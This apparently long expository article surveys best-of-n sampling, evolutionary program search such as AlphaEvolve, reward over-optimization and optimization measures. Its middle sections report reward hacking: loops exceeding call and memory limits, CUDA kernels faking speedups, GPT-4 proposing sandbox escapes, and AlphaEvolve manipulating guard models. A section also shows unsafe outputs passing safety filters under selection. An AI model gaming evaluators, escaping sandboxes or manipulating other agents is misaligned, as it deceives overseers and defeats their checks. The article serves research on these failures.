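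Cobbe and colleagues found that sampling 100 solutions per problem and choosing the one a verifier scored highest improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions and then began to fall. They suggest that larger searches were more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

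Two details of the experiment make this plausible. The labels depended only on the final answer, so some solutions with faulty reasoning were labeled correct in the verifier's training data. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, which suggested to the researchers that verifiers often relied on fairly crude cues to tell good solutions from bad ones.

The main difficulty in studying over-optimization is measuring true quality, since collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they used best-of-n to select responses by proxy score and judged the quality of those responses by their gold score.

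The gold score first rose and then fell as $n$ increased. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimization sets in. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that it predicted the results well.

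The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the peak is at $d = 2$, reaching it takes about 150 samples (a KL divergence of 4 nats). The gain disappears at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million samples (16 nats). On this curve, a developer who draws somewhat too many samples loses only a little quality, because each further step in KL divergence requires multiplying the number of samples.

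Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the benefit of selection. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable generator did not exploit the scorer more in this experiment.

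The gold model is a language model of the same family as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that human judges would notice. If it does, the experiment understates over-optimization.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with newer models. The gold model is a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The experiments vary the number of preference comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits the results well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. This function grows so slowly that, if the gain from selection were proportional to it, the 500-fold increase in $M$ would raise the gain by only about 40%.

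### A proof that more samples can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how the quality of best-of-n depends on the accuracy of the scorer. They measure the shortfall, the difference in average true quality between the loop's outputs and those of some better policy. Once $n$ is large enough, and ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

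Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality, $C$ is larger when the model rarely produces the better policy's outputs, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on a single sample. As $n$ grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain an answer the scorer badly overrates.

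Suppose D is worthless but the scorer gives it a perfect 1, and the scorer is exactly right about the other answers, including A, which it scores 0.9. The mean squared error is only $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$, because D makes up 1% of samples. But at 100 samples, the loop returns D 63% of the time, and the second term reaches 1, the whole range of quality.

The second term is more than a pessimistic estimate. Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best number of samples balances the two terms, but it depends on quantities that vary from prompt to prompt and that a developer usually doesn't know. (The paper also proposes a selection method that limits the damage from drawing too many.)

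They tested best-of-n with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, compared with a single sample, when each reward model chose from 8,192 samples. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover maths and chemistry, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
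| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a single sample. The other three reward models improved accuracy on every benchmark, even at 8,192 samples. The margins of error on MMLU and MATH are about 4 to 6 points, so OASST's results there could be noise. Over-optimization is therefore a risk with a weak scorer, but these results don't suggest that large batches usually make answers worse.

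### How many times can quality turn?

According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, as the number of samples $n$ grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises and then begins to fall, drawing more samples therefore won't make it recover. The theorem requires that true quality be bounded and that stronger selection consistently shift probability toward higher scores, which best-of-n does.

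Which way quality moves depends on how it changes with the score at the two ends of the range. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Case | Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | As samples increase, average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with score | rises with score | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises with score | falls with score | rises, then falls |
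| Reward grokking | falls with score | rises with score | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score | falls |

The theorem needs a further assumption, however. Suppose the lower half of outputs by score are wrong and those from the median to the 99th percentile are right. The top 1% are wrong too, apart from the top one in a million, which are right. Best-of-n is then correct 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with 10, 0.1% with 1,000 and almost always with 10 million. Quality rises, falls and rises again, although it is bounded and the selection method meets the theorem's conditions. (The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$.)

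For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true quality itself has at most one turning point when plotted against score percentile. This assumption is reasonable for a scorer that works well up to some level and then becomes steadily less reliable, but it is harder to justify for a scorer with several unrelated flaws.

Khalaf and colleagues also deliberately produced a decline in true quality. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made proxy and true quality identical except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. True quality rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more samples. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned, softer selection method gave about 10% higher quality from around 50 samples onward.

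A second experiment used small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs to imitate disagreement between human judges. With some of these proxies, true quality again rose and then fell. With others, selecting by score lowered true quality from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

### Selection behind a safety filter

Developers often put a safety filter in front of the scorer. The loop draws $n$ samples, discards those the filter classifies as unsafe, and returns the highest-scoring of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens to the unsafe outputs the filter misses.

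Suppose that 1% of a model's samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output. A loop that draws $n$ samples returns one of these with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, just as it returns D in the running example. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how accurate the filter and the scorer are on average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output, the loop is likely to return one after drawing on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples.

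Choosing the highest-scoring sample can favor unsafe outputs even when the scorer doesn't generally prefer them. In a simulation, 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed it, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe outputs had lower average scores than the safe ones, but the scorer's errors on them were five times as large. The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the samples that passed the filter kept the share near its starting level, so the increase came from choosing by score.

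The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests, filtered its responses with Llama Guard 3 and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. Another classifier judged whether each returned response was unsafe. The share judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256.

With Skywork, a different reward model, in place of Beaver, the share instead fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety judgments were the same for both reward models. With 256 samples, filtering left only unsafe responses in 1.6% of cases under either model. An unsafe response outscored every safe one in another 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork.

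Whether best-of-n increased or reduced the risk therefore depended on the reward model. A test on single responses could easily miss this, since with one sample there is nothing to rank and both reward models gave the same 9.1%. A classifier that makes some errors judged the responses' safety, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the two reward models.

The theory covers only independent samples. Wachi and colleagues expect that loops that use earlier scores to steer later attempts could amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they did not test this.

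### Why an exact checker changes the result

If the scorer makes no errors, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the rising term in Huang, Block and colleagues' bound disappears, so extra samples can only help. If the model produces a correct solution with probability $p$, best-of-n returns one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and its accuracy over a benchmark equals coverage.

For example, Wang, Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs from GPT-4o-mini for each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For 82% of the problems, at least one program passed all the hidden tests, so a loop that scored programs with those tests would have returned a passing program for each of those problems.

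A proof assistant such as Lean is the closest thing to an exact checker in practice. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so unless the program has a bug, a larger search can't find an invalid proof that it accepts. Test suites don't guarantee this, because incorrect code can pass every test.

Even a proof assistant only checks a proof against the formal statement it receives. If that statement doesn't match what the user meant, a valid proof of it may be worthless, and the check is only a proxy for what the user wants, even though it is exact.

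One advantage of a pass-or-fail check over a reward model here is that it doesn't rank the outputs that pass, so the loop doesn't favor those that exploit a loophole. If 10% of samples are correct, 1% exploit a loophole and the rest fail, about one in eleven accepted outputs exploits the loophole, however many samples the loop draws.

That protection is weakest on hard problems. If one sample in 100,000 is correct and one in 1,000 exploits a loophole, about 99% of the samples that pass will be exploits. Drawing more samples then mainly raises the chance that the loop returns an exploit in cases where a smaller search would have found nothing that passed.

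## What changes when a search loop builds on its own best results?

Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely, but a loop that feeds its highest-scoring results back to the model isn't bound by that limit. Each round starts from the best results so far, so the loop can reach outputs that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

### Cumulative selection

Suppose the task is to guess a 20-digit code. A random guess is right with probability $10^{-20}$. If the only feedback is whether the whole code is right, 200 different guesses succeed with probability $2 \times 10^{-18}$, and no strategy for choosing them does better.

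Suppose a scorer counts the correct digits. A loop can start from any code, try all ten values in the first position, keep the value with the highest score, and then do the same for each remaining position. It finds the whole code in at most $10 \times 20 = 200$ evaluations. With the same scorer, the best of 200 random guesses usually has only 6 or 7 correct digits, compared with an average of 2 for a single guess.

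KL divergence expresses the difference in bits. Moving from $10^{20}$ equally likely codes to a single one takes 66 bits, while selecting from 200 independent guesses can never supply more than $\log_2 200$. The loop gets there with twenty small selections, each worth $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and the bits add up:

$$20 \log_2 10 \approx 66.4 \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \log_2 200 \approx 7.6$$

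Best-of-n would need on the order of $10^{20}$ guesses to do the same. For a code with $L$ positions and $k$ possible values in each, the loop needs at most $kL$ evaluations, while there are $k^L$ possible codes.

All of this depends on a score that rewards partial progress. The digit code is an unusually easy case, because each digit is right or wrong regardless of the others. In a program, the effect of one change often depends on several others, and a loop can get stuck when every small change lowers the score even though a much better program exists.

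### Scoring unfinished solutions

Beam search applies cumulative selection to a solution while the model is still writing it:

1. Ask the model for several possible first steps.
2. Score each partial solution.
3. Keep the few with the highest scores and ask the model for several ways to continue each one.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete.

Other forms of tree search can also return to a branch they had set aside. The scorer is often a reward model that rates each step.

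Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model proposes a correct next step 20% of the time. About one in 10 million samples gets all ten steps right, and about one in 50,000 batches of 200 samples contains a correct proof. A beam search that tries 20 options for each step, with a scorer that always recognizes a correct one, finds the proof 89% of the time. It also writes a tenth as many steps as the batch.

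But the scorer now has to be right ten times in a row. If it picks a wrong step 10% of the time when a correct one is available, the search succeeds only about 31% of the time, because every later step builds on the mistake. Keeping several partial solutions at each stage gives some protection but requires more evaluations.

### An evolutionary loop, step by step

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The loop then repeats four steps:

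1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores in a prompt, and have a language model write an edit to the parent.
3. Apply the edit and run the new program through the evaluation function, often starting with easy tests to weed out failures cheaply.
4. Store the new program and its score in the database, which favours the better programs when it supplies later parents.

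The database also preserves some variety so the search doesn't narrow too early to variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely at inference time, without training on the target problem (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The loop made 15 successive edits to a program that searches for multiplication schemes. Its score combined the lowest number of multiplications the program reached with the share of random starting points that reached it. That share provided the partial credit, because an edit could raise the score by making a good result more frequent, even before the program found anything new.

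Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google measured that gain after deployment, so it doesn't just reflect a flaw in the simulator that scored the candidates.

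Novikov and colleagues tested whether building on earlier results matters by giving the model the same starting program every time, which makes the loop much more like best-of-n. On both problems they tried, this version's final scores were clearly lower than the full system's for the same computing budget. They averaged only three runs of each version.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it works best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than a count of touching cylinders, which does not increase for a near miss.

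Another of their experiments shows how closely the results can follow the score. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the fewest tiles needed to cover a square grid in a certain way. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for grids of every size, but the evaluation function only tested sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, but its performance on others was inconsistent.

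Evolutionary search has also done well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) cites two systems by Berman. The first evolved Python programs with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 2024 and solved 53.6% of the puzzles at about $29 per puzzle. The second evolved written instructions with Grok-4 in 2025 and solved 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle. The newer model probably accounts for part of the improvement.

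### Revision against a judge's score

A loop can also run without a pool of candidates. One model writes a draft, a second scores it and suggests changes, and the first revises it. Each new draft replaces the old one even if it is worse, so the loop doesn't select among drafts. The pressure toward a high score comes from the first model, which revises to raise the score and address the comments.

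Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge for five rounds, with different instructions for each role. Three people then rated each draft using the judge's scoring guide, without seeing other drafts of the same essay.

The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge then scored the revised drafts much higher than the raters did. In the last round, the judge's scores stayed high while the human ratings fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

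The history shared by the writer and the judge seems to be an important part of why the judge's scores diverge from those of human raters. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. However, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier rounds gave the drafts scores close to the human ones. If the essays had simply picked up features that GPT-3.5 overrates, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge and the human raters was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

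With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old and the set of essays was small, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens.

### How loops exploit their evaluators

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that prompts a language model for several improved versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the program on its own code, using GPT-4 as the model. Average performance on new instances of a test problem improved over the first three rounds. One of the improved programs also did better on other tasks, raising the score on a logic problem from 21% to 75%.

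The starting program was a form of best-of-n. Many of GPT-4's changes turned it into a multi-round search, most often a beam search that kept its best attempts and built on them.

The programs were supposed to limit how many times they called the model and the scorer. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits, most early programs still stayed within them. But programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the loop selected those. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%.

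Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model proposes to remove a safety restriction. They generated 10,000 independent improvements to the starting program, without selecting among them, and searched for signs that the new code would run outside its sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. They found such signs in 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and a written warning did not lower either rate. At GPT-4's rate, a loop that makes 500 proposals has an 88% chance of producing at least one like this. Whether the loop builds on that proposal depends on how the change affects the score.

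Sakana AI used evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark. The evolved kernels ran on average 3.13 times as fast as the ordinary versions, but 1.49 times as fast when the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws.

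Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times by skipping calculations that the tests didn't properly check, or by working only for the test inputs. One false 100-fold speedup adds about 0.5 to an average over 200 tasks, so a few are enough to distort the result. Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, on which their search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard code.

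An earlier Sakana system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had similar trouble. *KernelFoundry* (2026) remeasured a selection of its kernels and found that most of the speedups were smaller than Sakana had reported, though a few were larger. Differences in hardware or measurement may explain some of the changes.

A loop can also exploit a score while satisfying it exactly as written. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a loop meant to balance the work among a large model's "experts", parts of the network that each handle some of the input. The loop got a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

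*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits in one project. The loop evolved rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory when space runs out. The evaluator didn't enforce the limit on how many items a program could keep, and the loop found programs that exceeded it. In one long run, the highest score came at iteration 1,264 and turned out to be a measurement error. The paper instead reports the program from iteration 1,073, which the search had already thrown away.

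*Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software around a coding agent so that the agent would write code that both works and resists attack. One version got a perfect score on the 30 tasks used for the search, up from a combined score of 46.7 before evolution, but the paper calls this result an artifact. When the researchers ran a different evolutionary method, they repeatedly found programs that had copied the pattern of crashes in the search tasks into their own code.

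*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that exploits are especially harmful in this kind of loop because an inflated score makes a program more likely to become a parent. Its descendants can then take over the pool and make the rest of the search useless. In best-of-n, by contrast, an exploit in one batch has no effect on the next.

It isn't always obvious whether the loop or the model is pushing toward an exploit. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that solve a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. The programs asked the guards questions in English, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the questions confused the guards.

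Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then moved on to questions that manipulated the guards into abandoning their roles, and the average rose to the full $110. The proposing model had described this plan in its notes before the scores confirmed that it worked, so the pressure towards manipulation came from the model as well as the loop. Selection played a larger part in Zelikman and colleagues' experiment, where most of the early programs stayed within the limits and the loop favoured those that broke them.

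It is harder to say how often all this happens, because researchers tend to write up the surprising cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, but a collection like that can't give a rate. The best evidence comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics. It found that reward hacking was a frequent problem and remained common even after a second AI agent had checked each experiment's design for known loopholes.

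*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) argues more optimistically that running programs, instead of asking a person or a model to judge them, allows long and stable optimization without fear of hallucinations. Running a program does catch code that only sounds plausible, but the false CUDA speedups came from programs that ran and passed the tests.

### What still restrains a loop

Best-of-n can only choose among answers to the original prompt, while an evolutionary loop changes the prompt to include a high-scoring program. The model then mostly writes variations on that program, and a single likely edit may produce code that was almost impossible to get at the start.

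For example, suppose a model produces a certain exploit once in a million samples. Best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time. Now suppose two successive edits would also produce the exploit, and each edit appears once in a thousand proposals. If the first edit raises the score enough for the loop to build on it, a loop that makes 1,000 proposals one after another finds the exploit about 26% of the time.

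If the first edit doesn't raise the score, the loop loses this advantage. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends smooth scores because they help a search improve step by step, but they may also help it reach exploits the same way.

The model still limits the search through the edits it proposes. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published record on an easy problem for a few dollars but couldn't find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one. On another problem, AlphaEvolve did much better once they stated in the prompt that a better solution was possible. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at combining standard ideas but probably unsuited to problems that need deep new insights.

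Moghe and Chin reached a similar conclusion about their system for ARC-AGI-1. The system generated five candidate programs per puzzle and chose among them by testing them on the worked examples. This captured about 95% of what perfect selection could have achieved, so better scoring would have helped little. Letting the system look for new patterns when its first idea failed raised the share of puzzles solved from 57.5% to 67.25%.

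A stronger model loosens this limit for exploits as well as legitimate solutions. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 improved the starting program while GPT-3.5 usually made it worse, but GPT-4 also proposed leaving the sandbox more than three times as often. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiments, by contrast, GPT-4's scores stayed closer to the human ratings than GPT-3.5's did.

Developers can also restrict which changes the model may make. According to *Let the Barbarians In*, reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits.

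The evaluator is the other main restraint, and much of the practical work goes into closing its loopholes. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a search loop evolved programs to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. The evaluator supplied its own data and error measure, overriding any changes the programs made to them, which left far fewer ways to cheat. After about 900 programs, the best one trained the model in 172.68 seconds, only 1.4% faster than the previous record of 175.2.

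*Harmony Harness* tests security on tasks outside the set used for the search, so memorizing the search tasks doesn't help. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second AI agent reads each program that passes evaluation, and suspected exploits can't become parents. This stops an exploit from spreading if the agent recognizes it. But programs must now get past the agent as well as the evaluation, so the loop may start to favour exploits that the agent misses.

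The budget limits how many rounds the loop can run, which matters most when each evaluation takes a lot of computing time. Novikov and colleagues describe using about 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single program. The limit matters much less when evaluation takes little computing time and the score gives partial credit. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from the model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

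## Is a majority vote also a form of optimization?

Score-driven search optimizes a score by design, and there is a good objection to treating majority voting as different. The last step of a vote is an argmax over answer counts, so a vote maximizes agreement. It can even be rewritten as a best-of-n procedure that returns the same answer: draw $n$ samples, score each one by how many samples in the batch share its answer, and return a sample with the highest score.

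The objection is correct that a vote maximizes something, namely agreement. It is still an open question whether maximizing agreement has the effects that make people worry about optimization, such as finding rare outputs that exploit a flawed score.

### Two formal versions of the objection

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a technique from speech recognition and machine translation, treats the correct output as if it were a random draw from the model and picks the output that would do best on average. If $u(a,b)$ is the value of returning $a$ when the correct answer is $b$, the choice is

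$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_b P(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Let $u$ be 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The sum is then $P(a)$, and the best choice is the most probable answer. A vote estimates this sum from samples, so it is minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact matching as the measure of value.

Using a different measure can change which answer is chosen. Suppose a model answers 10 with probability 0.40, 20 with probability 0.35 and 21 with probability 0.25. Exact matching picks 10. If the aim is instead to minimize the average distance from the correct number, which gives near misses partial credit, the choice is 20.

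The formula is general enough to cover best-of-n too. If $u(a,b)$ equals an external score $s(a)$ for every $b$, the sum is $s(a)$ and the rule picks the highest-scoring answer. So the formula doesn't show that a vote behaves like score-driven search. In a vote, an answer gains value only by matching the model's other answers, while its score in best-of-n doesn't depend on them.

The other formal version describes a vote as *sharpening*, which means making a model's likely answers more likely and its unlikely ones less so. A simple way to do this is to raise each probability to a power $\beta$ above 1 and rescale:

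$$P_\beta(a) = \frac{P(a)^\beta}{\sum_b P(b)^\beta}$$

The formula does to whole answers what lowering the temperature does to single tokens. It also exactly describes a strict kind of vote, in which a program draws three samples, discards them unless all three agree, and repeats until they do. The probability of each returned answer follows the formula with $\beta = 3$. In the running example, where the model gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01, A rises to 79%, while B falls to 17%, C to 4%, and D to almost zero.

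An ordinary vote doesn't follow this formula exactly, but with enough samples it also picks the model's most probable answer. The score that sharpening maximizes is the model's own probability, so it adds no outside information about the answers.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a way to put a number on optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without any optimization. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is then

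$$-\log_2 \Pr(\text{the baseline gives an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures of optimization and gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the baseline does at least that well a quarter of the time, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimization.

The choice of baseline makes a big difference here. If the baseline treats the four answers in the running example as equally likely, a vote that returns A and a best-of-n loop that returns D both get 2 bits, because each returns the top answer in its own ordering. But that baseline gives the loops credit for what the model learned in training. A single sample from the model is a fairer baseline, and it gives very different results:

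| Loop | Ordering | Average for one sample | With very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, B, C, D (most common first) | 0.60 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Best-of-n | D, A, B, C (the scorer's ranking) | 0.64 bits | 6.64 bits |

A single sample averages more than zero bits because a random draw sometimes ranks near the top. The vote adds 0.4 bits when answers are ranked by how often they occur, and best-of-n adds 6 bits when they are ranked by the scorer.

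We can also judge the vote by the scorer's ranking, where A comes second. By that ranking, a large vote gives 0.97 bits, 0.33 more than a single sample. If the ranking were D, C, B, A instead, the vote would reduce the average from 0.81 bits to zero. A vote can therefore raise an external score, sometimes by a lot, but only when the common answers score well.

The measure in Yudkowsky's post doesn't depend on the number of trials. One reader complained about this, but it is an advantage when comparing loops. A vote among 10,000 samples takes a hundred times as much compute as a vote among 100, but in this example both measure about 1 bit.

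A more serious complaint is about the baseline. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley, and it isn't obvious how to calculate the probability that a taco would have turned up anyway. Another commenter pointed out that an observer who knew everything would find nothing improbable and so would never see an optimizer. The reply was that the baseline describes a hypothetical world with no optimizer, so knowing about the optimizer doesn't change the measure.

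Most of this difficulty goes away for inference loops, because anyone can run the model once and see what it does without the loop. The measure still leaves out the size of improvements. If the scorer gave D 1.000 and A 0.999, returning D would still count as 6.64 bits.

Yudkowsky also argues that it makes sense to call something an optimizer only if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict than a plain account of its mechanism would. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it "wants to come up heads" doesn't help us predict anything more.

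A majority vote is close to the coin, because saying that it "seeks agreement" adds little to saying that it returns the most common answer. An evolutionary search is different, because someone who has no idea what program it will produce can still predict that the program will score highly.

### What other definitions imply for a vote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer if it searches through a set of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly inside it. Good results alone aren't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

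Taken literally, this definition covers a voting program, which holds a list of candidate answers, stores a count for each and looks for the highest count. Best-of-n also fits, with scores in place of counts. The definition therefore supports the objection, at least for the small piece of code that picks the winner.

It is less clear that the vote's objective is interesting. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this isn't useful. *Defining optimization* raises the same problem for any sequence of events, since someone can always claim that whatever happened was the target.

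A majority vote has an objective that a single sample can fail to meet, which is to return the model's most common answer. But that objective depends only on the model's own behaviour. If retraining made B the most common answer, the same voting program would favour B instead.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. So fitting their definition is not by itself a reason to think a vote is dangerous.

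In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) identifies optimization by how a whole system behaves rather than by its internal workings. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and it keeps doing so after a disturbance. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeated correction. If someone overwrites its current estimate partway through, the program still arrives at the right number.

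By this standard, a vote that keeps drawing samples is an optimizing system. Suppose someone replaces the first 10 of 100 samples in the running example with votes for B. A's expected lead falls from 20 votes to 8, and A beats B about 83% of the time instead of 99%. With 1,000 samples, the same tampering has almost no effect, because the tally recovers as new samples arrive in the same proportions as before.

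Flint also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, but a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks its path. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. A majority vote seems to be a weak optimizing system like the ball.

Another of Flint's criteria, *retargetability*, separates the two loops more clearly. A system is retargetable if a very small change gives it a different target. Changing a few values in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, but no such small change will make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley. In a score-driven loop, an engineer can replace just the scoring function, and the same model and search will then look for short programs instead of fast ones.

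A vote offers much less room for this. An engineer could change one line so that it returns the least common answer, but no rule that uses only counts can prefer short programs to long ones. Voting theorists call such a rule *neutral*: if every sample that said A had said B and the reverse, the result would switch too. An external score is usually not neutral, because it favours some answers for what they contain. (Editing the prompt can change what a vote returns, but it changes the single samples as well, so the vote isn't the source of the new direction.)

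In *Selection vs Control* (2019), alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. *Selection* processes try many options, get feedback on each and keep only the final choice. *Control* processes, such as those in a thermostat or a guided missile, follow a single path through the world, correct themselves along the way and can't go back to try another.

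Majority voting and score-driven search both look like selection because they generate explicit options and discard most of them. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others. A filter has limited optimization power because it makes a single pass, while natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the process.

Best-of-n is a filter in this sense, and evolutionary search is repeated selection. A vote is also a filter, but an unusual one, because it gets no separate feedback about how good an option is and uses the extra samples to measure how common each answer is. Demski also observes that baselines are fairly objective for selection, because an outsider can compare the final choice with a random option, whereas a controller's alternatives are only hypothetical.

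### Is conditioning a model the same as maximizing a score?

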